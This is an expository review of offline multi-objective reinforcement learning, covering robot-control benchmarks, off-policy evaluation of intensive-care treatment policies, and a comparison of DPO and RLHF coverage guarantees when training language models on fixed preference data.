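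Missing weightings clearly lowered PEDA's hypervolume on amateur logs for the half-cheetah. Its best result was 5.77 million with both the broad and medium spreads, but only 4.86 million with the narrow one. That was 15% above the 4.21 million achieved by the narrow log's behaviour policies, but 16% below what PEDA reached with more varied data.

*Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also measured expected utility, the average weighted sum that users get if their weightings are spread evenly. On the hopper's amateur log, the paper's method had a hypervolume only 12% higher than MORvS(P)'s, but its expected utility was almost three times as high (4,060 against 1,400). When someone requested a weighting outside the log, PEDA often produced a policy far below the front, which expected utility counts but hypervolume discards.

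### Learning several trade-offs from logs made for one

Many existing logs come from policies trained for a single score. Lin and colleagues tested whether such logs could still support a range of compromises. They created a dataset called MOSB from D4RL, a standard collection of single-objective robot logs, by keeping every state and action and recalculating the scores for speed and energy saving separately. All its behaviour policies have the same fixed weighting, and it has between 0.2 and 2 million steps per log, compared with about 25 million in D4MORL.

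Their method, policy-regularized learning, does more than imitate. One network, the critic, estimates the long-run score of each action on each objective. Another, the policy, looks for actions that maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,L(s,a),$$

where *Q*_i is the critic's estimate for objective *i* and *L* is a penalty for differing from the logged actions. The number λ sets how closely the policy has to follow the log.

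The table shows the hypervolume, in tens of millions, for the logged runs and then for the learned policies. The results are for the version that uses a diffusion model, which can represent several very different ways of acting in the same state.

| Source of the log | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 1.32 → 3.56 | 1.19 → 1.37 | 0.95 → 1.27 |
| Replay buffer | 1.21 → 3.25 | 1.22 → 1.46 | 1.02 → 1.46 |
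| Partly trained and expert policies | 2.70 → 3.39 | 1.48 → 1.56 | 1.15 → 1.46 |

The learned front was larger in all nine cases, by 5% to 170%. MORvS(P), which used estimated weightings because the logs don't contain any, fell below the logged front in four of the nine.

A log made for one trade-off can contain others, because coverage depends on the actions in the log, whatever their intended purpose. A replay buffer stores what a policy did while it was still learning, including slow and clumsy attempts that scored badly on speed but used little energy. Logs that mix partly trained and expert policies contain at least two ways of moving. Because each step has separate scores, the critic can also value a careful stretch from one run followed by a fast stretch from another. The same kind of recombination made it possible to find the unlogged compromise in the two-turn conversation when the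 turns didn't affect each other.

The half-cheetah improved most with the log from a single partly trained policy. The energy penalty is the sum of the squared actions, so one way to save energy is to make smaller movements, and the log probably already contains most of the information needed to learn that. A log from a fully trained policy that nearly always took the same action in a given state would contain much less behavior to recombine, but none of the nine logs came from such a policy alone.

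Rescoring also requires a formula for the new objective. Energy use can be calculated exactly from the logged actions, but harmlessness has no such formula, so someone would have to reread old conversations to score them.

A log with many trade-offs can cause a different problem, because the penalty *L* pulls the policy towards all the logged actions, including those that suit other weightings. On the half-cheetah's expert log in D4MORL, the simplest version of the method reached a hypervolume of 2.85 million when it used every run, and 5.76 million when it used only runs whose scores matched the requested weighting.

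The tests weren't completely offline, because Lin and colleagues chose λ by running 30 trials in the simulator for each requested weighting, or 3,030 trials for the 101 weightings in their evaluation. On D4MORL's amateur logs, this tuning raised hypervolume by at most about 3% over a fixed λ. They don't give this comparison for MOSB, so it is unclear how much the wider fronts there depended on the extra trials. MOSB also has no reference front from policies trained for many weightings, so the results show that the learned fronts went beyond the logs but not how much they still missed.

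### Optimising fairness from a log

Instead of returning a policy for every weighting, FairDICE looks for one balanced policy. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, replace the weighted sum with a curved function of each objective's total score. In most of their experiments, the aim is to maximise Nash social welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the scores:

$$\sum_i \log V_i(\pi).$$

Going from 1 to 2 on one objective then counts as much as going from 10 to 20 on another, so a policy that neglects an objective scores poorly.

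In Kim and colleagues' small example, one action scores (1, 4) and another (3, 1). The best policy by this rule takes the first action 7/12 of the time and has average scores of about (1.83, 2.75). The rule implies weighting each objective by one divided by its average score, which gives weights of about 0.55 and 0.36. But with these weights, both actions have an ordinary weighted sum of exactly 2, so maximizing that sum can't select the balanced mixture.

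FairDICE learns these weights along with the policy. It also gives each logged situation-action pair an importance weight, which determines how strongly the policy should copy it. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to the log. In the example, if the first action makes up 70% of the log, one setting of the penalty moves the best mixture from 58% to 66% of that action. The importance weights multiply the frequencies in the log, so an action with zero frequency stays at zero whatever its weight.

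One FairDICE experiment used a small maze with three goals and a log of 300 runs of a policy that moved at random. Maximising the plain sum of the scores produced a policy that favoured the nearest goal. Maximising Nash social welfare produced a policy that visited the goals almost equally, and the total score fell by only about 5%. Jain's index, where 1 means perfect equality, was 0.996 for the balanced policy and 0.50 for the other.

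Kim and colleagues also reported strong results on D4MORL. FairDICE's policies lay on the front formed by PEDA and similar methods, and matched or beat the best welfare those methods reached in a search over weightings. But Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found an error in the code for these experiments. The program should have multiplied each action's log-probability by that action's own importance weight. It multiplied every log-probability by every weight, which gives

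$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i \log \pi(a_j \mid s_j) = \Bigl(\sum_i w_i\Bigr)\sum_j \log \pi(a_j \mid s_j).$$

The weights averaged 1, so their sum was constant and every logged action counted equally. The robot-control version of FairDICE therefore just copied the logged actions. The original researchers confirmed the error, which didn't affect the maze experiments.

The error also showed that, on D4MORL, a network that copied all the logged actions without receiving a weighting looked competitive with methods built to handle trade-offs. This is probably because the logs already contain good policies for a balanced range of weightings, so their average behaviour is a reasonable compromise.

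The error also meant that β had no effect on the policy, which explains why the choice of β seemed to make little difference. With the code corrected, Adema and colleagues found that FairDICE could learn fair policies that plain copying could not, and that it could handle 100 objectives and image observations. However, the results depended heavily on β, with no clear pattern across robots, and good results could require testing different values in the simulator. The method was also limited on logs biased towards one objective.

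### Removing part of the front

*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests FP2, a newer method that directly addresses missing weightings, on versions of D4MORL with 30% of the data removed. The Shattered version has gaps between the logged weightings, and the Narrow version is missing the ends of the range.

FP2 gradually turns random noise into a sequence of states and actions, guided by the weighting. It first trains on all the remaining data, then trains further on the best runs. These are the runs that no other run dominates, plus those that would be undominated if the first group were removed. For the ant's expert log, this selects 264 runs. In a noisy environment, many of the selected runs would have scored well by luck, an effect called the optimizer's curse. MuJoCo has little such noise because the robots' starting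 conditions vary only slightly.

The table compares hypervolume on the reduced expert logs with hypervolume on the full ones:

| Robot | MORvS(P), gaps | MORvS(P), ends missing | FP2, gaps | FP2, ends missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +0.3% | −4.7% | −0.8% | −2.5% |
| Half-cheetah | −0.9% | −5.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Hopper | +2.0% | −2.0% | −1.0% | 0% |
| Hopper, three objectives | −4.1% | −2.9% | −1.6% | +1.3% |
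| Swimmer | 0% | −4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Walker | 0% | −5.6% | 0% | 0% |

The gaps in the Shattered logs hardly affect even MORvS(P), which wasn't designed to handle them, so a high hypervolume on those logs is weak evidence that a method can fill gaps. The Narrow logs are a better test, because MORvS(P) loses between 2% and 6% on them and FP2 avoids most of that loss.

FP2 had a higher hypervolume than MODULI, an earlier method based on diffusion models, in 30 of 36 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1%. The median improvement in sparsity was 29%. Yang and colleagues conclude that FP2 mainly improves how evenly the front is covered, and that the quality of the offline data limits its hypervolume.

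They also scored FP2 only on the weightings missing from the Shattered expert logs. They then gave it runs with those weightings, trained it for another 1,000 steps and scored it again. The extra data changed hypervolume by between −3% and +4%. For most robots, FP2 did nearly as well on the missing weightings before training on them as after.

The hopper was an exception, which hypervolume alone would not have shown. Before the extra training, its hypervolume on the missing weightings was 1.95 × 10⁷, not far below the 2.10 × 10⁷ it reached over the whole range with the full log. But its alignment score, which compares the direction of the result with that of a reference point for the requested weighting, was only 0.54. The score is 1 when the directions agree and 0.5 when they are at right angles. The hopper had good policies available but often didn't use the one that matched the request.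 The extra data raised its alignment only to 0.60, while every other robot scored at least 0.91 after the extra training.

These experiments used the simulator during training too. Yang and colleagues saved the network version with the highest hypervolume in the first stage, and used both hypervolume and alignment to choose later versions. Measuring either requires running the policies. A hospital couldn't choose a treatment policy this way, because it would have to try many versions on patients.

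### Filling a gap and finding a new compromise

The missing trade-offs in the Shattered and Narrow tests were achievable, because PGMORL had found them by interacting with the simulator before they were removed from the data. The remaining data included good policies for nearby trade-offs. A robot that moves slightly faster usually needs only slightly different actions, so a network that blends neighbouring policies has a good chance of choosing the right actions.

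Removing a weighting from the log may not remove the actions that suit it. Policies for neighbouring weightings may use nearly the same actions, and the random multipliers in the amateur logs add further variety. For the hopper, the logged weightings put only about 0.32 to 0.56 of the total weight on running, so even the full benchmark covers a fairly small range of compromises.

The untried response C was a harder case because the same log was compatible with both a good C and a bad one. All of D4MORL's gaps are like the good C, with an achievable compromise between the logged neighbours. A method that always assumes such a compromise exists will do well, but its score won't show whether the log supported that assumption. MOSB is a stronger test because nobody chose its behaviour policies to cover a front, but its logs still contain varied movements to recombine.

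An experimenter could test the assumption with two simulators that behave identically for every logged action but differ for others. An unlogged way of moving would be an excellent compromise in the first simulator and make the robot fall in the second. An offline learner would receive the same log from both and, apart from randomness in training, return the same policies. Running those policies in both simulators would show how much performance they lose by not using that movement in the first or by using it in the second.

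## Intensive-care records, where the policy cannot be tried out

An untested treatment policy in intensive care could kill a patient, so researchers cannot run it to measure its scores, as they can with a robot policy in a simulator. They learn the policy from old patient records and must also use old records to estimate how good it is.

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) benchmarks offline methods on two objectives, keeping patients alive and keeping their stays short. It uses MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The state is a patient's vital signs and laboratory results at a given time, and the actions are treatments.

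The paper doesn't give the number of patients, the list of treatments or the formulas for the two scores. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical set-up based on an earlier version of the database. It covers 19,275 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 47 features per patient summarised every four hours. In each four-hour block, the policy picks one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, so there are 25 possible actions. The only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the patient survives.

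A score for length of stay needs a careful definition. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that it can reward premature discharge. Death also ends a stay, so if the score only counted days, a death on the first day would count as a success.

Bansal and Sharma compared six methods. Three take a weighting as input: PEDA DT, a version of the imitation method from the robot tests, and two forms of Conservative Pareto Q-Learning (CPQL), which differ in how the network uses the weighting. The other three produce one policy for all weightings. Behaviour cloning copies the clinicians, DDQN estimates the long-run score of each action, and CQL does the same but lowers its estimates for actions outside the data.

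### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value vector from records that a different policy produced. Importance sampling does this by reweighting the records. For *N* records, the estimated score on objective *i* is

$$\hat V_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n R_{i,n}, \qquad \rho_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here *R*_{i,n} is patient *n*'s total score on the objective, and μ is the clinicians' behaviour policy, which researchers usually have to estimate. Bansal and Sharma used the weighted version, which divides by the sum of the weights ρ_n instead of by *N*. This makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias.

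Suppose the new policy makes one definite choice at each of ten decisions, and clinicians made the same choice half the time. A record matches the policy at all ten decisions with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 records do. The others get a weight of zero. If eight of the ten matching patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 80%, and one more death among them would reduce it to 70%.

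Real records can be even less informative. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short record has fewer decisions that could differ from the policy's. If length of stay is one of the objectives, this could make a policy look much better than it is. The selection also affects survival estimates. In one of their comparisons, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed best because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither.

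A single patient can determine almost the whole estimate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluates a random policy on records from 500 patients, one of whom has about 99% of the total weight. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative, is 1.0.

### Predicting scores with a model

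Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the need for records that match from start to finish. It trains a model to predict the score that will follow each action if the new policy makes all the later decisions. For each logged step, the prediction should satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) \approx r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_i(s',a'),$$

where *r*_i is the immediate score, *s*′ is the next state and γ is a discount that can make later scores count less. After repeated fitting, researchers average the predictions over patients' first states. In the example with ten decisions, about 5,000 of the 10,000 records contain the policy's choice at any given decision, and FQE can learn from all of them.

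However, FQE assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next and that the model can represent the true scores. It also extrapolates from other cases to score treatments that no similar patient received.

A model built from patient records can greatly overestimate a learned policy's value. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as 100 and death as −100, and discounted later outcomes. The clinicians' policy scored about 30. The model estimated the learned policy's score at about 70, although saving every patient would have scored only about 50 at the average length of stay.

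Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) could check FQE's predictions in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* because they used a diabetes simulator. When the data kept the real timing of decisions, the predictions were reasonably accurate. When they averaged the data into blocks of two or four hours, FQE predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks, which are standard in sepsis research, did worse than the policy that had produced the data. The evaluation did not detect this because it used the same averaged data.

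Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights. They can reduce the variance, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that they still depend on the effective sample size.

### Two estimates that disagree

The table shows Bansal and Sharma's estimates for three of their eleven weightings, first by weighted importance sampling (WIS) and then by FQE. Each number is a weighted sum of the two scores, and higher is better.

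| Method | WIS, stay only | WIS, equal weights | WIS, survival only | FQE, stay only | FQE, equal weights | FQE, survival only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA DT | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.913 | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.529 |
| Conditioned CPQL | 0.911 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.259 | 0.323 | 0.352 |
| Adaptive CPQL | 0.912 | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.255 | 0.325 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.904 | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.529 |
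| CQL | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.590 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| DDQN | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that PEDA DT is more flexible than the fixed policies and that offline multi-objective learning is promising for critical care. Importance sampling ranks PEDA DT first whenever survival has at least 60% of the weight. But its confidence interval widens from 0.015 when only length of stay counts to 0.621 when only survival counts, so the estimate is least certain for survival, the more important objective.

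FQE ranks PEDA DT first when survival has between 10% and 70% of the weight, though at 60% and 70% its lead over DDQN is only 0.001. Above 70%, DDQN is ahead. When only survival counts, PEDA DT scores no better than a policy that imitates the clinicians.

The two methods' estimates differ most for CPQL, which often scores well under importance sampling but always ranks last under FQE. For CQL with survival only, importance sampling gives 0.883 with an interval 0.005 wide, while FQE gives 0.502 with an interval 0.002 wide. At least one of these intervals must be far too narrow. Zhao argues that disagreement between estimators is a result, and that researchers shouldn't hide it by choosing the more favourable number.

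The paper doesn't include the clinicians' own average score, which would have been a useful check because it needs no reweighting and should be close to the score for behaviour cloning.

The results also show little about the trade-off itself. For a fixed policy, the two ends of the table give its value on each objective. By FQE, DDQN scores 0.574 on survival and 0.567 on length of stay, while behaviour cloning scores 0.529 and 0.601, so neither dominates the other. But PEDA DT's policy changes with the weighting, and the paper gives only weighted sums, so a doctor can't see how much longer patients would stay in return for better survival.

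PEDA DT also seems not to follow the weighting reliably. With 10% of the weight on survival, its FQE score is 0.643. If neither objective's score can exceed 1, that policy must score at least 0.603 on length of stay, which is better than the 0.588 it scores with all the weight on length of stay.

### New compromises have the fewest records

Suppose that at each of ten decisions, clinicians chose a standard treatment 90% of the time and a lighter one 10% of the time, independently of their earlier choices. The number of complete matches among 10,000 records falls quickly as a policy departs from the standard treatment:

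| Decisions at which the policy chooses the lighter treatment | Expected matching records |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,487 |
| 1 | 387 |
| 2 | 43 |
| 3 | 5 |

If lighter treatment shortens stays, hundreds of records may match a policy that shortens them slightly, but only a handful may match one that shortens them a lot. The estimated front is therefore most reliable near the compromise the hospital already makes.

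FQE loses less data, but it has a similar problem if the effect of a treatment depends on earlier ones. About 1,000 patients had the lighter treatment at any one decision, but only about 10 had it at three particular decisions in a row. The estimate for a policy that uses it three times is therefore based mostly on patients who had it once or twice.

The same gaps affect learning. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With almost no data on what happened without treatment, the algorithm rated the rarely tried option above the one with known bad results. A pessimistic algorithm would avoid this error, but it would also avoid a lighter treatment that was better.

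### What the doctors knew

Sicker patients get more treatment and are also more likely to die, so treatment can look harmful when it helps. Statisticians call this confounding. Researchers can try to correct for it if the records show how sick each patient was.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, shows how much severity can distort an evaluation even when severity is recorded. A learned policy for prescribing drugs after a stroke seemed to outperform doctors by 0.0133 on a score based on disability after one year. Rhee then subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition before treatment and repeated the analysis. The estimated advantage fell to −0.0004. The subtraction changes every policy's true average by the same amount, so it shouldn't affect the differences between policies. The original advantage was therefore probably an error in the learning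 or the evaluation.

No such correction is possible for facts that nobody recorded. Suppose half of all patients are frail, which doctors can see at the bedside but don't write down. They give intensive treatment to 90% of frail patients and 10% of sturdy ones. The table shows survival rates and average stays:

| | Standard treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy patients | 90%, 5 days | 95%, 6 days |
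| Frail patients | 50%, 10 days | 60%, 11 days |
| Average in the records | 86%, 5.5 days | 63.5%, 10.5 days |
| Average if everyone had it | 70%, 7.5 days | 77.5%, 8.5 days |

Intensive treatment would save 7.5 more patients in every hundred than standard treatment but add a day to the average stay. This trade-off does not appear in the records, where standard treatment does better on both objectives.

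These records don't identify the trade-off, because they could also have come from a hospital where frailty made no difference and standard treatment really was better. Coverage is good: half the patients received each treatment, so the coverage coefficient is only 2. More records would only make the wrong answer more precise, and a pessimistic learner's margins of error would shrink around it.

The error can grow with the number of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which treatment has no effect. Half the patients have a hidden advantage and always do well, and the others always do badly. If doctors choose a treatment 59% of the time for the first group and 41% for the second, then among patients who received it at all ten decisions, about 97% do well. With unlimited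 data, off-policy evaluation would estimate a success rate of about 97% for always giving the treatment, although the true rate is 50%.

Namkoong and colleagues show how to calculate worst-case bounds when hidden facts affect only one decision and can change the odds of a treatment by at most a factor Γ. In a sepsis simulation, they compared policies with and without antibiotics at the first step. They could still identify the better policy with their method for Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound failed above 1.75. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose Γ, because the records can't show how much the doctors relied on unrecorded facts.

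### Recommendations and trials

The case for learning offline is strong despite these problems. A critically ill patient may not survive a bad experiment, and Frost and colleagues call the risks of exploring on patients unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Gottesman and colleagues argue that ignoring data that could improve care would also be unethical. They suggest using records to learn which of doctors' existing decisions work best, and keeping new policies close to current practice.

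A cautious system could follow this advice by making a recommendation only when enough similar patients received the treatment, and otherwise leaving the decision to the doctor. It could also offer several well-supported options, each with separate estimates for survival and length of stay. Zhao recommends building in absolute medical prohibitions as firm rules rather than as penalties, because an algorithm can trade off a penalty against other gains. Hospitals can also run a silent trial, in which the system makes recommendations that nobody acts on. Such a trial shows how often the system disagrees with doctors, but not what would have happened if they had followed its recommendations.

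Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline learning in healthcare and found that 45 relied on historical data alone to test their policies. Two others used simulators, and only three ran a prospective human trial.

Randomised trials can give reason to doubt an estimate made from records, as they did for vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule that would give the drug to 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice. In records from 227 hospitals, the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that is about 12% fewer deaths. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, advises caution because randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found only about 5% fewer deaths, with an uncertainty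 range that included no benefit. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks for unrecorded factors that influenced both treatment and survival, but acknowledge that such factors could still have affected their result.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that avoids this problem. Thirteen hospitals alternate each month between starting vasopressin early and starting it late, with the first strategy chosen at random, so a patient's frailty can't affect which strategy the hospital is using. Both strategies are within normal practice, doctors can depart from them, and an independent board reviews safety every six months. The trial also records days spent out of hospital, so it can measure both objectives.

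Such a trial needs many patients to provide evidence about just two points. The researchers expected about 2,050 patients to give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. Mapping a whole front this way would take many more. The trial also tests the general question of whether starting earlier helps, not Kalimouttou and colleagues' specific rule.

A trial's designers also have to decide how to combine the objectives. *Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock* (2025), a randomised trial in 86 centres, ranked mortality first, then time on life support, then length of hospital stay. Under a strict ranking like this, a shorter stay counts only between patients with the same results on the first two outcomes.

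## Training a language model on a fixed set of comparisons

A developer can sample a new response from a language model in seconds without hurting anyone, whereas a hospital can't try a new dose so quickly or safely. But the response provides no evidence about what people want until somebody judges it, and collecting human judgements is slow and expensive. Many developers therefore collect comparisons once and reuse them throughout training. This risks raising the probability of responses that nobody has compared.

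### From comparisons to a policy

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*\*(*x*,*y*), called its reward. The probability that a labeller prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\bigl(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\bigr),$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding five points to the reward of every response changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons can therefore identify how much better one response is than another, but not whether either is any good. The model also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Swamy and colleagues point out that labels pooled from people with different views often contain such cycles.

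Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the labels in two stages. The first stage trains a reward model *r̂* to make the observed labels as probable as possible:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr),$$

where *y*⁺ is the preferred response in each pair and *y*⁻ is the rejected one. In the second stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

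$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[\hat r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy π has drifted from the reference policy, and β sets its strength. If the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, moving to 60% and 40% produces a KL divergence of 0.02, while always giving the same one produces 0.69. The divergence is infinite if the policy ever gives a response that the reference policy never gives. Because the sum is an average over the current policy's responses, estimating it requires new samples from that policy but no new labels.

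The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so a response with zero probability stays at zero.

### Leaving out the reward model

The second stage of RLHF needs a lot of computation. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids it and needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the last formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

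$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the *Z*(*x*) term cancels. DPO can then train the policy directly on the labelled pairs by maximising

$$\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

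A policy trained this way has an implicit reward for each response, which depends on how much training has raised or lowered the response's probability.

Researchers at first described the two methods as equivalent because both come from the same objective. Song and colleagues showed in 2024 that they are equivalent only if the implicit reward is accurate for every possible response. Training on a fixed dataset can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the dataset.

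### Probability that leaks to a third response

The proof of this result needs only one prompt and three possible responses. Suppose the reference policy produces *y*₁ and *y*₂ half the time each and never produces *y*₃, so *y*₃ appears in no comparison. Let β be 1, and let the true rewards be 0.182 for *y*₁ and −0.223 for *y*₂. The formula for the best policy then gives probabilities of 0.6 for *y*₁ and 0.4 for *y*₂.

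Now suppose DPO produces a policy whose implicit rewards for *y*₁ and *y*₂ are both 0.1 too low. Each probability is then multiplied by *e*^−0.1, or about 0.905, and the rest has to go somewhere:

| Response | Reference policy | Best policy | Policy with an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₁ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.543 |
| *y*₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.362 |
| *y*₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |

The KL divergence is now infinite, so the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. But the policy still predicts the labels perfectly, because its ratio of *y*₁ to *y*₂ is 1.5, which correctly implies that labellers choose *y*₁ 60% of the time. More comparisons between *y*₁ and *y*₂ would therefore never reveal the error. A policy that gave *y*₃ 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% between *y*₁ and *y*₂ in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 would fit the labels equally well. Song and colleagues excluded such cases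 by assuming that the implicit rewards themselves, as well as the differences between them, are nearly right, and the proof still holds.

A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the divergence is large instead of infinite. If the reference policy gave *y*₃ one time in a million, the flawed policy's divergence would be about 1.02, compared with 0.02 for the best policy.

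The proof shows that the data don't rule out the flawed policy, but it doesn't show that DPO will choose it. However, several research groups have found that DPO training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so other responses must become more likely. Song and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 500 responses, half of which were left out of the comparisons. When DPO treated every response as unrelated to the others, the average probability of the omitted responses rose, whatever their rewards.

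Such a shift can also be an improvement. In another simulation, each of 100 responses had 16 known features, and the rewards were linear in them. The comparisons covered only half of the responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and RLHF still raised the probability of the best response, because the features connected it to responses that labellers had compared.

### Two coverage conditions

Let *J*(π) be a policy's true expected reward minus the KL penalty, and let π\* be the policy that maximises *J*. Song and colleagues assume that the comparisons come from the reference policy, and they write ε for the mean square of each method's reward error over that policy's responses.

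For DPO, they prove that if the reference policy covers every possible policy with a coefficient of at most *C*_all, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le O\bigl(C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\bigr).$$

If global coverage fails, the three-response argument shows that no such guarantee is possible.

For RLHF, they assume that the reward model's outputs always lie between −*R* and *R*. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most 2*R*/β. Only policies within that distance need to be covered, and if their largest coefficient is *C*_near,

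$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \le O\bigl(C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\bigr).$$

*C*_near is never larger than *C*_all and can be much smaller.

Without a bound on rewards, the reward model could give *y*₃ an unlimited reward, and RLHF could fail in the same way as DPO. Developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's outputs, but DPO has no separate reward to clip, and its implicit reward can be very large for a response with a tiny reference probability.

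The protection RLHF gives also depends on β. Suppose the reference policy produces *y*₃ one time in a million, and the reward model wrongly assigns it a reward of 1 and the other responses 0. The trained policy then produces *y*₃ about three times in a million with β at 1, 2% of the time with β at 0.1, and 99.8% of the time with β at 0.05. Song and colleagues used 0.05 in their experiments, though the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

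Even with a strong penalty, *C*_near can be large. If *R* and β are both 1, the theorem has to cover every policy with a divergence of up to 2. One of these policies gives *y*₃ about 18% of the time, so *C*_near is about 180,000, which isn't much better than the million required for DPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence can be small even when the ratio for a single response is very large. They conjecture that covering only the best policy is not enough for this form of RLHF. Earlier work showed that it can be enough with explicit pessimism, but the algorithm takes too much computation to run on language models.

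RLHF in this analysis samples new responses but gets no new labels for them, so it could not find out if *y*₃ were the best response of all. The new samples are useful because they show when the model has started giving responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and the penalty then pushes it back. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, instead attributes RLHF's advantage to the fact that online methods can explore good responses missing from the data.

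### Adding fresh samples to DPO

If the missing KL penalty is the problem, adding it to DPO should help. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, trains on the original pairs with the DPO formula and also samples new responses from the current model to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. It doesn't need new labels or a reward model.

They first tested HyPO on summarisation with two small models from the Pythia family, using GPT-4 to judge the summaries:

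| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also drifted less than DPO over five passes through the data. In a separate test on general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects win rates for response length. Further training with DPO raised the score to 28.4%, and training with HyPO instead raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

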